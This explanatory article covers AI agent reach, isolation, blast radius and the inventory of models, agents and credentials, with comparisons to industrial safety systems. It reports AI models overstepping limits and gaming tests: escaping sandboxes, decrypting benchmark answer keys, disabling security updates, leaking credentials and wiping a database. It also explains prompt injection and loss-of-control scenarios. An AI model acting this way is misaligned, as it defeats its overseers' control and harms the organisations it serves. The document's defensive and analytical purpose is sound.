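# Inventorying Compute and Models, and Isolating the Tools and Networks AI Agents Can Reach

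## What an AI agent is and what decides how far it can reach

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on what they return. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it can explain how to delete a file but cannot delete one. An agent can delete the file because the program carries out the model's requests on a machine, with a network connection and somebody's permissions. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process purchases, and the harm an agent can do depends on what its machine, connection and permissions let it access. To manage this risk, organisations keep an inventory, which is a maintained record of their machines, models, agents, tools and credentials, with the owners and the connections between them. They also isolate agents by dividing their systems so that each agent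 can reach only what its task needs.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (LLM stands for large language model). In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries also list memory, outside data and planning as parts of an agent. They note that some agents start other agents to handle parts of a job, which makes agents harder to count than ordinary programs.

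### One coding agent and one bug

Suppose a company's invoicing software prints the wrong date. Somebody files a bug report, and a developer hands it to a coding agent. The agent reads the report, installs a package (ready-made code that other people publish), edits one file, runs the tests and opens a pull request (a proposal to merge its change into the main copy of the code). This set-up is a slightly simplified version of the one that GitHub, the code-hosting service, documents for its Copilot cloud agent.

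The program that runs the loop is the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a final message, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. A call might, for example, run a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of these rounds.

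When a developer runs Codex from the command line, the model runs on a remote server, while the tool calls run on the developer's own computer. The agent's reach depends mostly on the machine that runs the tool calls. For Copilot, that machine is what GitHub calls an ephemeral development environment, a temporary workspace for the task. Such an environment is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes that can access only their own files and network but share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Both are kinds of sandbox, but they differ in how well they can contain what runs inside them.

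Traffic between the environment and the internet has to pass a firewall's rules, which makes the environment a network segment. Traffic that leaves the segment is called egress. To do anything on GitHub, the agent also needs a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves an identity and carries its permissions.

| Step | Machine | Network route | Tool | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
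| Read the bug report | Temporary environment | To GitHub, always open | None: the harness puts the text in the prompt | Read access to one repository |
| Install a package | Temporary environment | Through the firewall to a public package registry | Shell | None |
| Edit a file | Temporary environment, on its own disk | None | File editor or shell | None |
| Run the tests | Temporary environment | None needed | Shell | None, unless the company has added some |
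| Open a pull request | Temporary environment, then GitHub's servers | To GitHub | A function that only pushes changes | Write access to one branch |

The agent's reach is widest when it installs the package. GitHub switches on a recommended allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, which includes the package registries of a dozen programming languages. The firewall blocks other outside addresses and leaves a warning in the pull request. Once the package is installed, a stranger's code is inside the environment, and the test run may execute it with much the same access as the agent. That is why the nearly empty credential column matters. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, the agent gets none of the secrets that the company stores for its other automated jobs unless somebody adds them to Copilot's environment.

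In the cloud version of Codex, by contrast, packages are installed during a setup phase with network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline unless its owner has opened a connection. An offline agent that needs another package partway through its work cannot download it.

Both designs aim for least privilege, the rule of giving a user, program or agent only the permissions its present task needs. This is hard for agents because their tasks change, whereas a phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can settle the permissions once. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent whose user tells it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting service. The agent needs to open that issue and write in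 the comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. By then the agent may have read text that a stranger wrote, so it is risky to derive new permissions from the agent's context. Clearing the context removes that risk but also discards the agent's work. The bug-fixing agent doesn't achieve least privilege either, because its route to the package registries stays open through all five steps, though only one step uses it.

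### Likelihood and blast radius

Something in a set-up like this will eventually go wrong. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. The blast radius is the most harm an agent could do with the access it has. If *p* is the chance that a task goes wrong and *B* is the blast radius, the expected harm of one task is at most *p* × *B*. Model training, filters and human approval lower *p*, while isolation lowers *B*.

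Lowering *p* alone is not enough, because even a small chance of failure adds up over many tasks. If one task in a thousand fails, and failures are independent, a company that runs a thousand tasks has a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Attackers make this worse, because they choose their inputs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time still leaves 1% for somebody to exploit. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker had a hundred adaptive tries.

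Human approval lowers *p* less than one might hope. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention the more requests they got. Its automated replacement for human approval, a classifier that reviews commands, misses about 17% of the cases in which the agent goes further than it should.

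Meanwhile *B* has been growing. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. In April 2026 the company judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too large to ship the model. Better models alone therefore do not solve the problem, because companies respond to a lower failure rate by giving models more access.

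### Users, models and attackers

Anthropic distinguishes three causes of harm. One is user misuse, whether malicious or careless. For example, the developer with the invoicing bug might tell the agent to skip a check that annoys them or run a destructive command they don't understand.

Another is model misbehaviour, where the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. Its engineers expect stronger models to make fewer obvious mistakes but to find more ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The six agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate give a more everyday example, in which an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates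 because they require reboots.

Outside attackers are the remaining cause. They can attack the harness or the network equipment by conventional methods, or use prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it and take it for an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through material the agent consults, such as a web page. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* illustrates this with the first step of the coding example, a bug report whose description contains hidden instructions. GitHub removes invisible text and does not show the agent comments written by people without write access to the repository. Neither measure stops a visible instruction that a trusted colleague has copied into a report from a customer's email.

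Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, and the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that one is possible. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database runs a visitor's input as a command, and programmers can prevent this by marking the input as data. But a language model receives the developer's request and the customer's email as one stream of text, and the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says the technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a system with permissions that someone without them can trick it into using. *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes the NCSC's advice to reduce both the risk and the impact, and to consider not using a language model in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

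Another difficulty is that agents are supposed to pick up instructions as they work. An agent that reads a tool's manual and uses the tool accordingly is following text it found. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with web browsers, which constantly load code from strangers but track which site each script came from and confine it accordingly. Agents mostly lack a reliable record of where an instruction came from and a hard boundary to put around it.

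*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports the results of a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Some succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per deliberate attack, so they don't measure how often a company's ordinary tasks will go wrong, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the contest. Gray Swan has kept repeating the exercise, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

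The three causes are not always easy to tell apart. In a controlled internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine work and asked for help running it. The set-up steps included a request to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the text, a careless user pasted it in, and the model complied. Filters that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the request came from the user.

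A boundary would have worked here without anyone deciding who was at fault. A firewall that blocks unknown addresses does so whether the request comes from a user, a model or an attacker, and none of them can leak a credential from a sandbox that never contained it. This is the main argument for isolation, and it does not depend on the 24 out of 25. Isolation does not protect what is inside the boundary, so the bug-fixing agent can still wreck its own copy of the code. It also fails to protect what is outside if the boundary is breached.

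### Direct and transitive reach

An agent's direct reach is the set of systems it can contact or act on without going through another system. People tend to undercount these systems because an agent often has tools that its sandbox doesn't cover. Many agents accept extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting a model to outside programs called "MCP servers". Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, so MCP tools have to enforce their own limits. GitHub similarly warns that Copilot's firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps, and that sophisticated attacks may get around it.

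Allowlist entries also permit more than their names suggest. A site that an agent is allowed to read from may also accept uploads, for example. Anthropic came to treat each entry as a grant of every function available at that address.

Then there is what lies behind the permitted systems. Suppose the invoicing company stops using public registries and sets up a package mirror, an internal server with copies of approved packages. The mirror also delivers packages to a release server, which builds the version that customers use and holds the key for publishing it. The firewall lets the agent's sandbox contact the mirror and nothing else:

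sandbox → mirror → release server

The agent's direct reach is limited to the mirror, since the agent has no route to the release server. But if the agent can get the mirror to act on its behalf, or take the mirror over, it can do whatever the mirror can do to the release server, possibly including using the publishing key. Transitive reach is direct reach plus everything the agent can reach in this way, so here it includes both the mirror and the release server.

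A larger network can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from X to Y wherever control of X would let someone contact or act on Y. Direct reach is everything one arrow away from the sandbox, and transitive reach is everything that can be reached by following any chain of arrows. Transitive reach is a worst case, since a well-defended mirror may never be compromised, but the blast radius is a worst case too. Estimating it from the sandbox's own firewall rules will give the wrong answer, because a new arrow between two distant servers can enlarge the reach of every agent upstream without any change to the agents' own settings. The mirror in this example is a shared service, a system that several sandboxes or segments may use. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran through a shared service.

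An agent can itself be the system in the middle. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each action.

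The pull request in the coding example is also an arrow, because the company's servers run the agent's code once somebody merges it. GitHub therefore leaves some steps to people. The agent cannot approve or merge its own work, and the person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either. By default, the automated jobs that would run on the new code wait until someone with write access starts them.

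### Why the list and the boundary need each other

A company needs an inventory to map which systems can connect to which. If an engineer set up the release server years ago and left, and no record mentions it, nobody reviewing the mirror will ask whether the mirror should be able to contact it. But an inventory alone doesn't block any connections, even if it correctly lists the sandbox, the mirror and the release server, with an owner for each.

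Default deny, a rule that blocks every connection not explicitly permitted, partly protects systems that nobody has listed. A sandbox that may contact only the mirror cannot directly contact a forgotten server. But somebody had to know about the sandbox to put the rule around it. An agent that a developer started on a laptop last week has no such rule, and neither does an old connection out of the mirror.

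The six agencies combine the two practices in one recommendation. They advise organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key not in the registry. An unlisted agent then fails to connect, and the failed attempt reveals that it exists. This works only at boundaries that check the registry, so organisations still need boundaries in the right places.

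Responsibility for this work is split among developers, deployers and cloud providers. A developer trains and tests models, and controls their behaviour, their checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and the machines on which it lets unfinished models act. A deployer runs agents and decides which repositories, tools and credentials they get. A cloud provider supplies the machines, keeps customers' systems apart, and offers network rules and identity services, but it cannot know which connections a customer's task needs. One company may hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind Codex and manages the containers in which the cloud version runs. Responsibility can also be split within a deployer. By default, GitHub lets the administrator of a single repository add destinations to the agent's allowlist, so the agent may be able to reach more than the company's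 security team approved. The organisation's owners can switch this option off.

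## How agents acting through software differ from physical machines

Factories isolate dangerous machines with barriers and stop buttons, and some of this approach carries over to AI agents. But an agent's barrier consists mostly of settings, which a person can loosen from a keyboard. For example, a repository administrator can add a destination to Copilot's allowlist.

### A robot arm and a cloud token

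In a factory that makes pump housings, a robot arm bolted to the floor lifts hot castings onto a conveyor. A steel fence surrounds the arm, and opening its gate stops the arm. The company also uses a software agent to tidy its cloud storage. The agent has a token that lets it list, copy and delete files.

| | Robot arm in a fenced cell | Software agent with a cloud token |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The arm's length, plus the distance it could throw a casting | Everything the token permits, in any data centre, plus whatever the files there unlock |
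| Speed | One movement at a time | Many commands a second |
| Copies | One; a second costs money and floor space | As many as somebody starts, all able to use one token |
| Location | A known spot on the floor | The model, the harness and the files may be in different countries |
| Visibility of a breach | Noise and a bent fence | A log entry that may look like ordinary work |
| Reversibility | The factory can replace parts but cannot undo an injury | The company can restore deleted files if a backup survives, but cannot recall leaked ones |
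| Means of stopping | Emergency stop, gate switch | Stop the harness, revoke the token or close the network route |

A robot arm can strike somebody before a colleague presses the emergency stop, which is why its gate switch works automatically. An agent differs in how much damage it can do in a few seconds. Michael Vallas, of the security company Goldilock Secure, describes an agent at the company PocketOS that was trying to fix what looked like a configuration or credential problem. It found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to wipe the company's customer database and backups in nine seconds.

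Stopping the agent is also less final than stopping the arm. If the company revokes the token, the agent keeps running with any other credentials it has found. If the company stops the harness instead, the token still works for any other copy of the agent. Stopping the arm can be complicated too, because an arm that grips with an electromagnet will drop its casting if the emergency stop cuts all power. Designers may therefore stop the motors and keep the gripper powered, but the company still has only one arm to check, in one place.

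### The argument, premise by premise

The comparison suggests an argument for treating agents differently:

1. Geometry and force limit what a machine can reach.
2. Routes and permissions limit what an agent can reach.
3. Routes and permissions can change without anybody moving anything.
4. So whoever is responsible for an agent has to list its boundary and keep rechecking it.

Premise 1 holds for the physical arm, which cannot touch anything beyond its full extension. But software settings usually control how far and how fast it moves within that limit, so a fence that relies on those settings is partly a software boundary too. A machine can also cause harm far beyond its reach. A valve on a dam moves a short distance, but the water it releases may flood a valley. Many machines now have network connections through which an intruder could reach other systems. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues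 (2023) write in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, written for the US standards institute NIST, that industrial systems used to be isolated and ran on specialised hardware, but ordinary network technology has left them much less isolated. A machine's physical reach therefore tells us little about the total harm it can do.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a more careful version of premise 2. They describe an AI system by its deployment context (its use and surroundings), its affordances (its means of affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with those means). For example, a shell is an affordance, and the right to write to one folder is a permission. They advise deployers to consider every action an affordance could enable, including unintended ones.

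Any list is still likely to miss two kinds of route. A software flaw can open a route that nobody granted, and a person can be talked into granting one. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. Premise 2 is true if "routes" includes these cases, but then nobody can write the complete list that the conclusion requires, so a list of granted access needs testing as well as updating.

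Premise 3 is the strongest of the three. The agent at PocketOS could reach the production database without anything being moved, because a file it could read contained a credential. But the premise also applies to some physical machines. A supplier's software update can give an industrial controller a new internet connection without anyone moving the controller.

The conclusion also assumes that changes are frequent or go unreported. If every change to a route or permission had to pass through one reliable record, checking each change as it happened would be enough. Industrial networks come closer to this than office networks do. Stouffer and colleagues note that industrial traffic is more repeatable and predictable, and that operators often plan outages days or weeks ahead. A cloud account that dozens of developers can alter is at the other extreme. The argument therefore supports rechecking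 a boundary about as often as it can change, which is more or less continually for an agent with a shell and a cloud token. An alternative is to make the boundary harder to change.

### Unplugging, air gaps and snapshots

One objection is that every agent runs on a physical computer, which can be unplugged. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases an emergency plan on this dependence. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and electric power. Denying the system this infrastructure would contain it, whatever permissions it had.

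The objection is right for a single agent on a known machine, but it gets weaker as the work spreads to other machines. Switching off a developer's laptop stops the tool calls that Codex runs there, but it does not stop a cloud job that the agent started an hour earlier. Gruetzemacher also plans for a hypothetical case in which a hostile system leaves dormant copies on other devices, so that the problem returns when power is restored. Even in an ordinary case, somebody has to find every copy before switching off the machines.

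Shutting down a software agent can also disrupt other people, because its server may run other customers' work. In Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response, governments shut down power and other critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic collateral damage. People will hesitate to use such measures. For accidental failures, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions that operators prepare in advance and can quickly reset. He compares them to the SCRAM, the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Being able to reset them easily limits the disruption from a false alarm.

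Air gaps and one-way links are a better objection because they give software a physical boundary. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between two systems. A data diode, or unidirectional gateway, is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. One common design has a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side, with no component that could send anything back. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance stresses that hardware enforces the direction, whereas a firewall can be reprogrammed. Premise 3 fails at such a boundary because somebody has to go there to change the equipment.

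The protection a data diode gives depends on its direction. A diode that only lets measurements out of a plant stops commands from coming in, but it doesn't keep the measurements secret. Reversing it stops data from leaving but lets malicious files in. Most software agents also need traffic in both directions. The bug-fixing agent must request a package before it can receive one, and a cloud model must receive a prompt before it can reply. People can also bridge an air gap temporarily by carrying a maintenance laptop or a memory stick across it, so someone still has to check that the gap exists.

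Vallas, whose company has a commercial interest in physical isolation, proposes equipment that cuts a network link when security software raises an alarm. In the PocketOS case, the software would have had to raise the alarm within nine seconds, while the agent was using a valid credential. Vallas also recommends protecting backups with hardware that software commands cannot override, which looks more useful because it does not require anyone to detect the attack first.

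Software agents are easier to contain than physical machines in some ways. After a mistake, an operator can restore a computer from a snapshot, a saved copy of its whole state, whereas a factory cannot undo a worker's injury. Developers can also build a replica of a software environment and let an agent fail in it repeatedly. These advantages mostly hold for damage inside a sandbox, and they are a good reason to give agents temporary workspaces.

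Rollback, however, only undoes changes inside the sandbox. Restoring a snapshot does not recall an email, reverse a payment or make a leaked key secret again, and it does not help if the agent can delete the snapshots too. Good behaviour in a replica also may not carry over to the real system, since Anthropic has seen Claude identify the benchmark it was taking. A replica for a physical machine also has to imitate heat, friction and wear.

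### When an agent connects to industrial equipment

The two cases overlap when an agent can influence operational technology (OT), meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The main guidance on this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with seven other agencies. It sorts uses of AI by the long-standing Purdue model, which arranges industrial systems in levels by how close they are to the physical process.

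| Purdue level | What it contains | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and actuators such as motors and valves | A source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers for a process, cell or line | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help keep a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens for one process or line | Early warnings of equipment trouble |
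| 3 | Site-wide systems, including archives of measurements | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Agents and language models that improve workflows or analyse data from the plant |

In the pump factory, the arm's motors belong to level 0, its controller to level 1 and the storage agent to level 4. CISA notes that plants typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the industrial network.

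Stouffer and colleagues recommend firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a level 4 device cannot directly contact anything at level 2 or below. They also advise making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic. A diode between levels 2 and 3 would protect the lower levels from an attack higher up. With firewalls alone, the storage agent has no direct reach to the arm's controller, but its transitive reach may include the controller if it can take over one system at each level on the way down.

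Levels describe function, but two machines with the same function may need different protection. IEC 62443, a series of industrial security standards, therefore divides a plant by risk. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a zone is a group of assets that belong together because of their risk, and zones communicate through conduits. ISA (2020), the International Society of Automation's edition of the part on risk assessment, defines a conduit as a logical grouping of communication channels that share security requirements and connect two or more zones. A zone is much like a segment in an ordinary network, and a conduit is the permitted connection between zones.

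The plant's owner assesses the risk of each zone and conduit and sets a target security level. There are four levels, which correspond to increasingly strong adversaries. IEC explains that the target is really a list of seven numbers, one each for:

- identification and authentication
- control of use
- system integrity
- data confidentiality
- restricted data flow
- timely response to events
- availability of resources

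In one of the standard's examples, (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), the owner cares little about confidentiality and a great deal about integrity and availability. That might suit the robot cell, where the arm's position needs little secrecy but a false command could hurt somebody. Older equipment often cannot meet a requirement directly, so the standard also accepts compensating measures.

Even a well-designed conduit can't stop an agent from sending a bad decision in a permitted message, because it restricts only which systems exchange which kinds of message. If the storage agent gains the right to send production schedules to level 3, the conduit will let through a schedule that would overheat the furnace.

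Zero trust addresses another weakness, which is trusting everything inside a boundary. The system checks each request close to the resource and keeps re-evaluating the permission, which builds some of the argument's rechecking into the network. CISA and four other US government bodies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) in April. Virtualization Review's *Federal Zero Trust Guide Puts OT Security Under IT Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the guide covers zones and conduits, asset visibility, and access controls. Stouffer and colleagues had warned that some controllers cannot support the necessary technology, and suggested using zero trust mainly at level 3 and above.

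### Safety systems that the controller cannot overrule

Plants with dangerous processes have another layer of protection, which does not depend on anyone having drawn the network correctly. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, such as valves, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set threshold. According to Stouffer and colleagues, engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate (air-gapped) from the ordinary control system. An agent that had taken over the ordinary controller could try to raise the pressure, but the safety system would still open the relief valve.

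Some modern products combine control and safety systems and let them communicate, which gives operators more information but also adds a path between the systems. A physical key switch is one simple defence. Stouffer and colleagues recommend leaving the keys of controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. On equipment that enforces the switch setting, a remote agent cannot reprogram the device until someone turns the key in person.

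Software agents can have something similar. In *Disconnected but resilient*, Meyer and Larmanjat (2026) of Google Cloud propose fixed safety interlocks between a model and its tools. If the model orders a robot arm to move outside its safe range, the interlock blocks the order and puts the agent into a safe state. They say this greatly reduces the effect of a bad order, though it does not necessarily make one less likely.

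An interlock that checks orders one at a time can miss a harmful combination. For example, ten permitted orders to add a little water may together overfill a tank. A safety system that measures the water level will react regardless of the orders given. But engineers design safety systems around hazards they have identified, and an agent may cause damage that nobody anticipated, or ruin a month's production without crossing a safety threshold.

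### What the agencies advise

CISA and its partners start by asking whether a plant needs AI, since an established method may be enough. If the plant needs it, they prefer designs in which the industrial network pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent way back in. When data must reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfers and staging areas with audits. Their example is a maintenance system with read-only access that recommends when to take equipment out of service. People then decide what to do through the plant's usual process for approving changes.

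The agencies are warier of AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise plants to limit such control unless a human is in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Human approval does not fully solve the problem, because Claude Code's users paid less attention as permission requests multiplied, and the agencies warn that false alarms from AI overload and distract operators.

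The agencies also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls below a set threshold. This works only if staff can still run the plant by hand, so the agencies recommend training that preserves those skills.

The agencies ask for an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, not only models. If a scheduling program uses a model's forecasts, switching off the model affects the program too. Operators should log each component's inputs and outputs, and give the AI an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. Suppliers now build AI into industrial devices, and it sometimes needs internet access, so buyers should demand details of these features and the ability to disable them. All of this is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly concern ordinary IT.

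### Cutting the connection

Suppose the security team sees two agents behaving strangely and cuts both off. One is the agent fixing the invoicing bug. Its temporary environment may contain a half-edited file, but no customer uses that file, and a developer can start again. The cut costs a few minutes. (It would be riskier halfway through a change to a live database, though many databases can undo an incomplete change.)

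The other agent drives a cart that carries castings across the factory at 2 metres per second. It runs on a remote server and sends speed commands over a wireless link, and the cart follows the latest command until another arrives. A worker steps out 3 metres ahead just as the team cuts the link. The cart's controller waits one second before it treats the link as lost, then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, because harder braking would make the load slide. With speed *v*, waiting time *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is:

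*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 2 × 1 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 4 metres

The cart hits the worker. It would have stopped in about 2 metres if the link had stayed up and the agent had braked at once. Cutting the cart's wait before braking when the signal drops to 0.2 seconds would reduce the distance to 2.4 metres, but then every brief loss of signal would halt the cart. Stouffer and colleagues describe the general problem. Industrial systems typically fail to a known safe state, and losing the network can trigger that response, so engineers have to decide how much disruption a machine should tolerate before it does.

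A better design gives the cart its own obstacle sensor and brake, which the agent cannot override. The security team can then cut the link at any moment, because the cart can stop for the worker without the agent.

Meyer and Larmanjat would go further and have some agents switch to a smaller model on the device when the connection fails. This keeps a drone or vehicle working, but cutting the connection then no longer stops the agent. They accept that operators need a way to halt a rogue agent even when it is offline. CISA and its partners recommend a fallback to conventional automation, which avoids much of the difficulty when the safe action is simple, such as stopping the cart. A drone has to keep flying until it can land, but a fixed landing routine may manage that without a language model.

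## What an inventory of compute, models and agents must record

Before the security team could cut off the bug-fixing agent or the factory cart, it had to know that the agent existed, where it ran and what would stop it. An inventory should hold those answers, but they depend on what it counts. Suppose the invoicing company fine-tunes a small open model (trains it further on the company's own data) to sort customers' emails. The company keeps the weights in cloud storage, in a backup and on an engineer's workstation. Four copies run on rented machines, and two agents use them.

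One, three, four and two are all defensible answers if an auditor asks how many models the company has. A thief needs only one of the three stored files. If the model misbehaves, the team has to stop the four running copies, and deleting the file in cloud storage won't stop them.

### The kinds of entry

An inventory that can answer both questions needs about seven kinds of entry:

- Compute: accelerators (chips such as GPUs that do a neural network's arithmetic), the clusters that join them, and cloud accounts. A rented machine may last an hour, so the account that can start machines is the more durable thing to list.
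- Weights and checkpoints: the files of numbers that a model has learned, with every location that stores a copy.
- Running instances: weights loaded into a machine's memory and answering requests.
- Agents: one running instance may serve many agents, and one agent may switch between models, so agents need entries of their own.
- Tools and tool servers, such as an MCP server and the functions it offers.
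- Credentials: those of tools and services as well as those of agents.
- Shared services, such as the package mirror.

A workable rule is to give two things separate entries if somebody could stop one, move it or change its permissions without changing the other. An agent and its tool server therefore get separate entries, because the server may keep working for other agents after the first one stops. The rule is harder to apply in four common cases.

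An exact copy of a weights file is the same version in a new location, so it needs only a new line in the existing entry. A fine-tuned copy is a new version and needs its own entry, because the extra training has changed how the model behaves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how to govern models in use, finds that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, so the company can't assume that the parent's safety tests still apply. Some fine-tuning produces only a small file of changes that works together with the original weights. That file also needs its own entry, with a link to the parent.

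The coding agent might start a sub-agent that searches the code for date functions and exits after six seconds. No person could keep an entry for every sub-agent, and an entry would be useless by the time anyone read it. The inventory can instead record each type of sub-agent, with which agent may start it, which tools it has, how many can run at once and for how long. The harness then logs each sub-agent with its parent and its start and end times. If sub-agents of a type use only the parent's tools and credentials, a line in the parent's entry is enough. A type with a key that the parent lacks needs its own entry, linked from the parent's entry because the parent decides what the sub-agent does with the key.

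A company that reaches a model through a vendor's API (a connection for programs) has no weights to list and usually doesn't know which machine runs the model, so the vendor's inventory has to cover the weights and running instances. The company can record the vendor, the model version, the key it uses and the data it sends. The version is the least reliable of these because a vendor may replace the model without changing its name. Ansari lists a deployer lying about which model it runs as a threat, and a customer who sees only the answers can rarely check. The company should still list the agent itself if the harness and tools run on its machines.

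The last case is an agent inside purchased software. An update to an accounting package might add an assistant that reads invoices and sends emails. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft, warn that such features are not always easy to identify. The assistant is an agent if a model in it chooses and calls tools, even if the customer can't see the harness. The employee who manages the purchase can serve as its owner. Facts the supplier won't disclose should be recorded as "unknown", because a blank under "permitted connections" looks like "none".

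### The fields

Every entry needs an owner and a purpose. The other fields vary with the kind of thing:

| Kind | Version and location | Permissions and permitted connections | How to stop it | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Type and number of chips; data centre or cloud region | Who may start jobs; which networks it joins | Cancel the jobs and suspend the account | End of the lease or project |
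| Weights | Version, parent version, every storage location | Who and what may read or copy them | Delete every copy | Date for deletion or review |
| Running instance | Version of the weights; machine | Which users and agents may query it | Shut it down and switch off automatic restarts | End of the deployment |
| Agent | Versions of harness, model and instructions; sandbox | Tools, credentials and network destinations | Stop the harness and revoke its credentials | End of the task, or next review |
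| Tool server | Software version; machine | Its own credentials; systems it contacts; agents that may call it | Disable it for all callers | Next review |
| Credential | An identifier, never the secret itself; where the secret is | What it opens, and for whom | Revoke it | The date on which it stops working |
| Shared service | Software version; machines | Its users, and every system that accepts its output | Disconnect its users, or switch it off | Next review |

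The owner field can cover several jobs. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public sources, including AI developers' safety frameworks, to work out who controls a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They could identify the mechanisms that enforce limits, such as access control, command allowlists and sandboxes, but not who writes the policies those mechanisms enforce or who has the authority to pause or restrict the agent. The sources did name somebody who could expand a deployment. The researchers caution that companies may have people in the missing roles without disclosing them. Even so, the gap in public documents is a good reason to record separately who answers for an agent's purpose, who sets its permissions and who may stop it, including outside working hours.

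The stop field should also record when to stop the agent. *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary on Inside Privacy, lists defining "conditions for disabling AI autonomy" among the draft's suggestions. One condition might be that the agent has tried to use a key that isn't in its entry. Without a defined condition, whoever is on duty has to decide under pressure whether stopping the agent is an overreaction.

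A token can stop working automatically on its expiry date, but a weights file stays on the disk until somebody deletes it. The expiry date for weights is therefore only a reminder unless software enforces it.

Commercial products already fill in some of these fields. Microsoft's *Review AI agent, model, and app inventory* describes a dashboard that lists agents, models, MCP servers and other AI applications, and shows each one's activity, the sensitivity of the data involved, its security configuration and how users access it. The inventory should record permissions separately from activity, because an agent that is allowed to delete backups but has never done so will look harmless in an activity log.

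Microsoft also notes that one agent can appear in two of its inventories, one for security and the other for health and cost. This is reasonable as long as both use the same identifier. Otherwise the company may count the agent twice, or retire it in one inventory and leave it active in the other.

### From a list to a graph

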